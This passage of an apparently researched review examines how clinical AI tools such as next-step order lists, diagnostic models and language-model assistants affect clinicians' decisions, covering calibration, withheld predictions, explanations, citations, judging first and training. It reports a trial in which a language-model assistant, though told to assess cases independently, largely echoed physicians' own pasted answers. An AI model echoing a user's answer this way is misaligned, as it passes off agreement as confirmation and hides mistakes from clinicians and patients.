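The calibration error of 0.275 is weak evidence of poor calibration, because it comes from ten cases sorted into ten bins. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% probability to the only case in a bin, the gap between the probability and the outcome is 0.3 if the diagnosis is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so it averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A well-calibrated model could therefore have a large error in such a small test. But the developers can't show that the probabilities are well calibrated either, which is reason enough not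 to print them beside a diagnosis of cerebral malaria.

The severity label improves on a probability alone because it gives the clinician some idea of how much harm a missed diagnosis would cause. If the third diagnosis on the list is labelled critical, the clinician may sensibly test for it even though it is unlikely.

A confidence bar that fills four fifths of its track looks like 80%, so it still shows the unreliable number, only less precisely. If clinicians shouldn't rely on the number, the display should leave out the bar too.

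Without the bar, a clinician can still take the first item for a recommendation. Walusimbi and colleagues consider the order more reliable than the probabilities, but the evidence for this is limited. The first diagnosis was right in 8 of the 10 cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 49% to 94%, and the test cases came from the same templates as much of the training data. For recommending tests, the task closest to next-step prediction, the first answer was right only 20% of the time. Walusimbi and colleagues think some of these failures were clinically acceptable near misses, but they call this step the weakest link in the system. Without probabilities, a ranked list of tests gives clinicians no warning of this, because it looks the same whether its first item is right 20% or 80% of the time.

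Aletheia also asks for more of the patient's history before suggesting tests, and offers a likely diagnosis only after someone has entered the test results. These stages limit the harm from a wrong first guess. A next-step list in the order screen has no such stages, and a doctor can act on its first item with one click. Replacing the list's percentages with ranks would remove a misleading number but would not correct the more basic misunderstanding that the list is advice.

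### Withholding doubtful predictions

With selective prediction, the software hides predictions that are probably wrong and tells the user it has done so. Early support came from simulations. The Beijing researchers used their knee-scan results to find the range of model outputs where the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. For the 16 of 200 scans in that range, the researchers replaced each clinician's AI-assisted diagnosis with the one the same clinician had made without AI. The number of times the AI misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while the number of times it corrected one fell only from 833 to 806.

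These numbers are encouraging, though the researchers chose the range and estimated its benefit on the same scans, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They also assumed that a clinician who sees a withheld prediction will decide exactly as if there were no AI.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, made the same assumption in a larger simulation with emergency department records. A second model, the auditor, identified predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the simulation hid them. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, and fixed rules determined when the AI would change them. Simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it was more serious than their own assessment. They always accepted such predictions for certain patients, such as the elderly and those with severe complaints, and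 accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else. When the model was better than the clinicians, clinicians who used it with the doubtful predictions hidden also did better than clinicians alone. But the rules did not let the simulated clinicians react to the hiding itself, and Brown and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how it affects trust and decisions.

#### An experiment with 259 clinicians

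In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. The clinicians treated simulated patients, based on 45 real cases, with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have any combination of three causes: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with drugs that remove fluid; and COPD, a chronic lung disease treated with steroids.

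Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the model's score for all three diseases. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful scores. Three of the six patients had at least one doubtful prediction.

The researchers rescaled the scores, which ran from 0 to 100, so that 50 marked a positive diagnosis for all three diseases. They chose a cut-off for each disease so that the model would diagnose it as often as it occurred in their data, which was 31% of patients for pneumonia and 8% for COPD. They then spread the outputs below the cut-off over 0 to 50 and those above it over 51 to 100. With a cut-off of 0.3, for example, a raw output of 0.65 would appear as about 75. The rescaled scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 75 does not mean a 75% chance of the disease.

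Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. No real system could detect its own errors this well, so the experiment measures how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal filter.

These are the results for the doubtful predictions. Bold figures differ significantly from the decisions without AI.

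| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | **50%** | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | **41%** | **42%** |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | **55%** | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | **53%** | 62% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the software withheld its prediction, even though it had shown them no false information about those diseases. For respiratory failure this may be a bad tradeoff, since Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment can do more harm than overtreatment.

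Some caution is warranted because diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses (from 39% to 46%) was not significant. Everyone also treated the patients without AI first, and no group continued without it, so some of the change could come from the order of the cases.

Selective prediction may still be the best of the three arrangements. For the predictions that were mostly right, which both groups saw, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% with every prediction shown and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting the results to account for the doubtful predictions, which were 28 of the 135, gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with selective prediction. But this calculation relies on the nearly ideal filter, and it counts a missed antibiotic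 as no worse than an unneeded one.

#### Why silence was not neutral

Before they could continue, clinicians in the selective-prediction group had to confirm that the patient "may or may not" have the disease and that they should make their own assessment. They should therefore have known that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why the confirmation was not enough.

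Some clinicians may have taken a missing score as a "no" anyway. Others may have given too much weight to the diseases that did have scores, because these came to mind more easily. For example, if the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure but withholds the one for pneumonia, the clinician may decide that heart failure explains the patient's breathlessness and stop looking before she considers antibiotics. This second explanation would apply only when the software hides part of its output. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

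Withholding a prediction may also change how likely a disease should seem. Suppose 40 of 100 breathless patients have pneumonia. The software makes a prediction for 30 of those 40, whose X-rays are easy to interpret, and for 30 of the other 60, which leaves 10 patients with pneumonia and 30 without it who get no prediction. A patient with no prediction then has a 25% chance of pneumonia, compared with 40% for the whole group, so a clinician would be right to consider it less likely. A withheld prediction is uninformative only if the software withholds predictions equally often for patients with and without the disease. Clinicians can't work out the difference at the bedside, but a developer could calculate it and tell them.

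The diagnosis results fit the idea that clinicians took a withheld prediction as a mild "no". When the software withheld its prediction, they missed more diseases than when working alone, but also diagnosed fewer that weren't there (21% instead of 28%). Neither change was significant, and their accuracy hardly changed. For treatments, the additional misses came with no reduction in unneeded treatments.

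#### Experience with decision support

The rise in missed treatments came mostly from the 181 clinicians who said they had never used decision support in their practice. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. For the 78 who had used decision support, the rate was only 2 points higher, and their accuracy recovered fully.

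Experienced users may have learned what software can and can't do, which would be an argument for training. But the comparison was exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it for significance. The experienced group was also older, more often male, and included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The question, whether clinicians had ever "interacted with a clinical decision support tool", was also broad, because that term covers the drug alerts found in most hospital record systems. Some who answered no had probably used such alerts without thinking of them as decision support.

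#### What a next-step list could withhold

Aletheia also withholds some answers, but based on the type of question rather than the model's confidence about the patient. Before the language model runs, ordinary code checks the clinician's request and refuses certain kinds of question, such as those about drug doses for children. A refusal therefore gives the clinician no hint about the diagnosis. In a test of 21 requests, the code refused the 9 it should have refused and allowed the other 12. A hospital could use a similar rule to keep irreversible procedures off a next-step list, whatever their scores.

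Hiding individual suggestions when the model is unsure would be riskier. Jabbour and colleagues had only three diseases, so they could leave a visible gap beside the word "pneumonia". A next-step model may choose from more than a thousand procedures, so if one were hidden, the doctor would see a shorter list that still looked complete.

Withholding the whole list and giving a reason about the data, such as "too few similar patients to make a forecast", would probably be safer, because the doctor would have no partial list to anchor on. For TS4NAP, this might mean withholding the list for patients with long histories, for whom its suggestions are weakest. The doctor might still infer from the message that the patient is unusual, which would often be true of patients with such long histories.

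## Reasons, citations and the timing of advice

The heart attack patient's doctor can see from a low percentage that the stent may be a bad suggestion, but not why. If she can also see the reasons for the suggestion, she may notice that the program didn't account for the patient's bleeding ulcer, or that it matched him with patients who had a different type of heart attack. The FDA exempts software whose reasoning a professional can review, partly in the hope that the professional will notice such problems. Designers can also hide the suggestion until the doctor has made her own plan, so that she has something to compare it with.

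### When an explanation can expose a mistake

An explanation helps a doctor catch bad advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose a program explains every suggestion and is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right suggestions. If she also finds it convincing for 90% of the wrong ones, the chance that a suggestion is right is 80% whether or not she is convinced, so the explanations don't help her decide which suggestions to reject. But if she finds it convincing for only 30% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 92% when she is convinced and falls to 36% when she isn't.

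To help a clinician judge a suggestion, an explanation has to be less convincing when the suggestion is wrong, and she has to be able to recognise the difference in the time she has. An explanation that is equally convincing either way can do harm, because it may make her surer of the wrong suggestions.

### Similar patients as an explanation

The obvious way to explain a TS4NAP suggestion is to show the past patients it came from. This would expose some mistakes but not others.

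| What is wrong with suggesting a stent | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| The closest matches had a different type of heart attack | Different diagnosis codes, if she compares them |
| The program found hardly any similar patients | A few cases with low similarity |
| The man has a bleeding ulcer that another hospital treated | Nothing unusual |
| His angiogram shows disease that needs bypass surgery | Nothing unusual |
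| Doctors at this hospital place too many stents | Many similar patients who had a stent |

The last case is the most troubling because the more unnecessary stents the hospital's doctors place, the more past patients the program can show in support of the next one, which makes its explanation more convincing. The explanation is accurate about where the suggestion came from, but it doesn't show whether those patients needed their stents. Adding their outcomes would help only a little, because of confounding by indication.

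*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a study of AI diagnosis, found that examples worked well as explanations, while a written logical account on its own did not make people more satisfied. But people can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong answer. The paper also notes that an AI may be wrong about an individual because it gave the most likely outcome. Showing similar patients is a poor way to reveal such an error, because most of them had the usual outcome.

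### Heatmaps that showed the fault

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* in which explanations should have revealed that a model was faulty. In 13 American states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, as in the team's later experiment on withheld predictions. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three.

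About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith write that one of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

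Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. With AI, their accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). A modest benefit is still possible, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse with the biased model and heatmaps than with no AI.

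These explanations did look different when the advice was wrong, so they technically met the condition. But clinicians still had to notice that the colour lay over bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless for this patient. A plain sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80" would have been much easier to act on, but a developer who knew enough to write it would fix the model instead.

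Heatmaps have not helped specialists much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the conditions came in that order.

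*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, however, found some evidence that explanations can help ordinary people reading radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right answer. A bad explanation can apparently make people reconsider, though a doctor with little time may be less inclined to do so.

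### Written reasons

Language-model assistants present explanations in prose, which is easier to read and to believe than a heatmap. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Bokov and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may justify an answer after the fact and omit the information that produced it. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give language models, cites similar research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of the answers.

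A model that can write fluent reasons for a right answer can usually write them for a wrong one too. Citations seem to be a better check because the doctor can read the source and see whether it supports the answer.

### What citations did to physicians' decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own.

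Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. (The published counts imply that CORA had also given the right answer in 6 of those 23 cases, so its advice can't have misled anyone there.)

Chanda and colleagues then applied the two measures of appropriate reliance, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, separately to answers with and without apparent support.

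| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support in the citations followed good advice more than twice as often, but they also gave up most of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

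The same counts show how well the citations met the condition for a useful explanation. At least one citation seemed supportive in 71% of the cases where CORA was right (top row) and 48% of those where it was wrong (bottom row), which is a small difference. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the time if none did. Physicians reacted to apparent support much more strongly than this gap warranted. They changed their answer in at least 75% of the disagreements with apparent support but may have done so in as few as 25% of those without it.

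In the 144 disagreements with apparent support, the physicians ended up right 101 times, but they would have been right 121 times if they had always adopted CORA's answer, so it would be too simple to conclude that they trusted it too much. Across all 736 decisions, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it. Deferring to software that accurate improves exam results on average, but few next-step lists have a record of such accuracy.

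The figures by apparent support are associations, because good and bad citations weren't assigned at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer plausible may have read the passages more generously, so the change of mind could have produced the rating rather than resulted from it. The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure, so there was almost certainly a large gap, but its size is uncertain. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations did more good than harm.

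#### How a wrong answer comes to look supported

A cited passage can cover the right disease and treatment without showing that the treatment suits the patient. Suppose an assistant suggests a stent for the man with the heart attack and cites a real guideline that recommends opening a blocked artery quickly. He does have a blocked artery, but if he also has severe disease in his other arteries, the passage doesn't address whether he should have bypass surgery.

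Chanda and colleagues propose testing software that warns when its search found only weak evidence, shows whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject, and requires an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. The second feature would be the most useful and is probably the hardest to build. Software that could reliably tell whether a source proves its answer would give fewer wrong answers in the first place.

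If developers of next-step lists attached a guideline to each predicted step, a forecast of what a doctor's colleagues usually do would seem to have the guideline's authority. The citation also wouldn't tell her anything new. If the predicted step were a stent for a heart attack, for example, the citation would show that doctors accept stents as a treatment for heart attacks in general, which she already knows.

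The physicians in the CORA study had already committed to their own answer and examined every source, both of which should protect against bad advice. They still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed supported.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Committing to an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. The idea comes partly from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and having to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

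The analysis included 199 ordinary Americans recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

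| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy when it appeared immediately, and cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss without reducing overall accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that making a judgment before seeing the advice works better than a simple delay.

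Participants tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes better. Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, as measured by choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement. The two groups gained about equally at spotting the ingredient alone (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%), so the inequality may be smaller than it sounds.

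People who judge first may defend their initial answer against good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) compared 19 veterinary radiologists' readings of X-rays when they recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's and when they saw the AI's from the start. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was accurate, and found it less useful. Judging first would replace overreliance with underreliance if its only effect were to reduce agreement.

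### Two experiments with physicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians AI advice before and after they gave their own answers. The trial involved 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources, such as UpToDate and Google. They then saw the AI's assessment and a critique of theirs, and could revise their answers.

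The second group scored 75% before they saw the AI and 82% afterwards. The group that saw the AI first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. However, the physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to choosing from a next-step list.

This is evidence against requiring every doctor to judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, but it mainly applies when the software is better than the doctor. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who let it influence them more would tend to score higher. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects a doctor when the software is wrong. Even when physicians judged first, their scores on diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the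 AI, though they rose in 36%.

The trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI's answers often matched the physician's when the physician judged first. These physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to assess the case independently. In a sample of these cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases, compared with 24%. If the AI copies a physician's mistake, the physician loses a chance to catch it and may take the agreement as confirmation.

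Designers can avoid this by having the software make its prediction before the doctor enters a plan and hide the prediction until she has finished. This matters less for TS4NAP than for ClinicNet, which updates with every new entry and could easily repeat the orders she has just placed.

#### When the software starts to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong advice. Its 48 participants, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, it was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials, then 60%, then 50%, and it was always wrong in the last ten. Half the participants judged each recording before they saw the AI's answer.

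Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Given the published spread of scores, chance could explain that gap on its own, but the pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups.

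Participants who judged first stayed about equally accurate in their unaided classifications throughout, but they became less confident in them. Many recorded a correct answer and then replaced it with the AI's wrong one. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. Judging first protects a doctor only if she is willing to keep her answer when the software disagrees, and a claim of 96% accuracy gives her a reason to defer to the software.

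The program in this study was wrong every time, which is an extreme case, and the participants had no patient to examine. Still, this is the most direct test of whether medical staff handle wrong advice better when they make their own judgment first, and it found no benefit.

Recent work also gives little support to the opposite fear, that doctors who commit to a diagnosis first become too stubborn to take good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. They accepted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements and corrected 384 errors in 1,300 assessments. They also changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, but the AI had agreed with the right answer in 33 of those cases and disagreed in only 13. No group saw the AI's diagnosis first, so the study can't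 show whether these clinicians would have accepted even more advice in that order.

### Evidence from trainee teachers

The best evidence for judging before seeing advice comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran a randomized experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed results from 218 of them. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two of the three groups also received AI recommendations, half of which contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished every task. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, based on the inference that this student was disengaged.

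| Share with both plan and reason right | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |

Trainees who saw misleading advice before making their own judgment copied both its plan and its reason 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who judged first. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a group that had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

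When the advice was good, judging first lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Yan rightly does not treat the two orders as equivalent in this case, because the confidence interval is compatible with a drop from 66% to about 54%.

That uncertainty matters a great deal for deciding whether to adopt the method. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong. If judging first gains 16.2 points on wrong advice and costs c points on good advice, it pays when

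16.2w > c(1 − w).

If judging first lowers the score by one point when the advice is right, it is still better overall as long as more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If it lowers the score by 12 points, at least 43% of the advice would have to be wrong. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, which favours judging first in the overall average. A hospital would also have to consider how much harm each kind of error does.

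Judging first helped the trainee teachers but not the people listening to heart sounds, possibly because the teachers had to choose a reason as well as a plan, so they had an argument to set against the AI's. Someone who has marked a heart sound as normal has only an impression. The 96% figure may also have made the heart-sound participants doubt themselves. Nobody has tested either explanation. If the first is right, a doctor who wants bypass surgery should record her reason as well as her choice.

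### Time, annoyance and empty answers

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, though perhaps not by much. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they judged first and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's advice first. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For fifteen patients, that would add 23 minutes. Doctors on a ward usually have to form a plan anyway, so most of the added time would go on writing it down.

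Annoyance may be the greater problem, because annoyed doctors can defeat the method without breaking any rule. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce both performance and trust. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has even found that forcing makes automation bias worse. This could plausibly happen if a doctor must enter a plan before seeing each next-step list. She may soon type "continue treatment" just to get past the box, which leaves her with nothing to compare the list with.

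Patients seem to prefer that doctors form their own judgment before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reacted badly to a physician who used diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had first formed an independent judgment. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice changed less.

#### Giving a reason before accepting

The software could show the list and ask the doctor for a reason when she accepts a suggestion, instead of asking for a plan in advance. This takes less time, since she writes nothing if she ignores the list. But by then she has seen the stent at the top, and people are good at finding reasons for something they are about to do.

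There is hardly any direct evidence on asking clinicians to give reasons for accepting a recommendation. The rating step in the CORA study comes close, and it did not stop physicians from accepting wrong answers that seemed well supported. The wording of the question may matter. A physician who is asked why she agrees with a recommended stent can copy the program's own explanation ("similar patients had a stent"). Asking her what on the patient's angiogram favours a stent over surgery requires her to look at evidence the program never used.

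#### Fitting this to a next-step list

A hospital could require these steps only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as placing a stent or operating, and waive them when the patient is so unstable that even a minute's delay is dangerous.

For the remaining orders, the software could wait until the doctor has entered her own and then show only the common steps she left out. This might remind her of the ultrasound for the man with the new murmur, if enough similar patients had one. She would have fewer comparisons to make, and the list could not anchor her first plan. But it would only prompt her to add orders. An endocrinologist who had sensibly left out free thyroxine for a child with obesity would be reminded to order it.

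Even if judging first doesn't improve the decision, it also lets the software save the doctor's plan before showing her the list, which gives the hospital a record of what she would have done without it. Developers could train the next version on those plans instead of on orders that the list had already influenced, which would weaken the feedback loop between predictions and practice. The list could still have some influence on the plans, since a doctor who has seen it every day for a year may have learned what it usually suggests.

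## Training clinicians and checking how they use predictions

The safeguards described so far change what the heart attack patient's doctor sees or when she sees it. The hospital can also teach the doctor what a next-step list means before she uses one, and check afterwards how she and her colleagues respond to it.

### Four things called training

| Kind of training | What it could change | What it could not change |
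|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy, such as a course on how models work and why they make mistakes | Whether she expects mistakes at all | It can't tell her which suggestion on the screen is wrong |
| Instruction in one tool's output | Whether she reads "Stent: 60%" as a forecast of what doctors will do | It doesn't give her the medical knowledge to judge the stent |
| Practice with feedback on cases where the tool fails | Whether she recognises its typical mistakes | It may not prepare her for other mistakes, and may make her reject good suggestions |
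| Clinical experience | Whether she has a firm judgment of her own to set against the list | It doesn't explain what the list's scores mean |

Clinical experience is the best-studied protection against overreliance, but the evidence is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, however, even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate. Experience may also protect doctors less against a next-step list than against a false diagnosis, because the list predicts what experienced doctors usually do. If they order too many thyroid tests, a list that includes those tests will look right to them.

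### Physicians who had already taken a course

A randomized trial in Pakistan shows that doctors can follow wrong advice even after 20 hours of training on AI. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed the training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

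In a study described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They had ordinary reference material and recommendations from GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

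Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next diagnostic steps. Physicians shown error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those shown the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

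These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the cases with errors was twice as large, or about 28 points.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that automation bias can survive 20 hours of training, but not whether the training reduced it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* doesn't answer this question either, because all 60 of its physicians had AI training and the trial tested the effect of access to a language model.

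#### Adding a warning light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's later trial of a behavioural nudge, a change to the display that steers people without taking away any choice. The 72 physicians again had AI training, which lasted at least ten hours and included hands-on practice, according to Decentrialz's copy of the trial's registration, which has the same title. They worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

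One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was averaged across three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

That is encouraging, though the interval includes both trivial and large benefits. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, but the light probably produced most of the benefit, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, so there were far more errors for the light to flag than there would be with a good tool.

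The physicians got a second opinion on each case from the light, as well as a reminder to be careful. This would be hard to copy for a next-step list by adding more models of the same kind. Three models trained on one hospital's records would probably all predict the stent, because doctors there usually place one, and the light would turn green. A useful checker would have to assess whether the stent is appropriate.

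### A trial that randomized training itself

In *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training by giving it to only some of 18 dental students in Copenhagen. The students looked at X-rays of 292 teeth with deep decay and predicted whether drilling would expose the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth. They could see an AI model's prediction for each tooth.

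Nine students first had an hour of individual training on how the model worked, how its accuracy compared with experienced dentists', and its drawbacks, including that nobody can see how it reaches a prediction. They then practised on 11 X-rays, choosing the line that marked the shortest distance between the decay and the pulp, and learned the right answer after each one. They needed 8 correct answers to continue. The other nine students watched a five-minute video about the cases.

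The trained students agreed with the AI more often (83% of the time, against 76%), though the difference was not statistically significant. They were hardly more accurate (69% against 68%).

Agreement was the trial's main outcome, and Ramezanzade and colleagues treat the increase as a reason to study the training further. But the published averages suggest that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The model was right for 78% of the teeth. Let *a* be the share of all teeth for which students followed a right prediction, and *b* the share for which they followed a wrong one. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction is automatically right, so

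a + b = agreement

a + (0.22 − b) = accuracy.

Solving these for each group gives the last two rows of this table:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 68% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 83% | 78% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 82% | 68% |

The trained students followed wrong predictions about as readily as right ones. For every 100 teeth, they agreed with the AI about seven more times than the untrained students did. About four of these extra agreements were with correct predictions and three were with wrong ones.

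With nine students in each group, this result could be due to chance, and rounding in the published figures could shift the last row by a few points. Ramezanzade and colleagues calculate that a full trial would need at least 31 students per group to detect the difference in agreement. Even if the course improved agreement in such a trial, it could still make overreliance worse, so agreement alone isn't enough to judge a course.

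The students also got no practice on the AI's mistakes during the hour. The feedback was on their own reading of X-rays, which is closer to ordinary clinical teaching.

### Practice on the tool's mistakes

Practice with feedback may work. In the experiment with coloured dots, most volunteers learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI's inflated confidence, because they saw the right answer each time. But the physicians who tested an ineffective drug on 60 fictitious patients also saw every outcome, and they still believed the AI's labels. Teachers should therefore tell doctors whether a suggestion was appropriate and why, instead of just showing them the patient's outcome.

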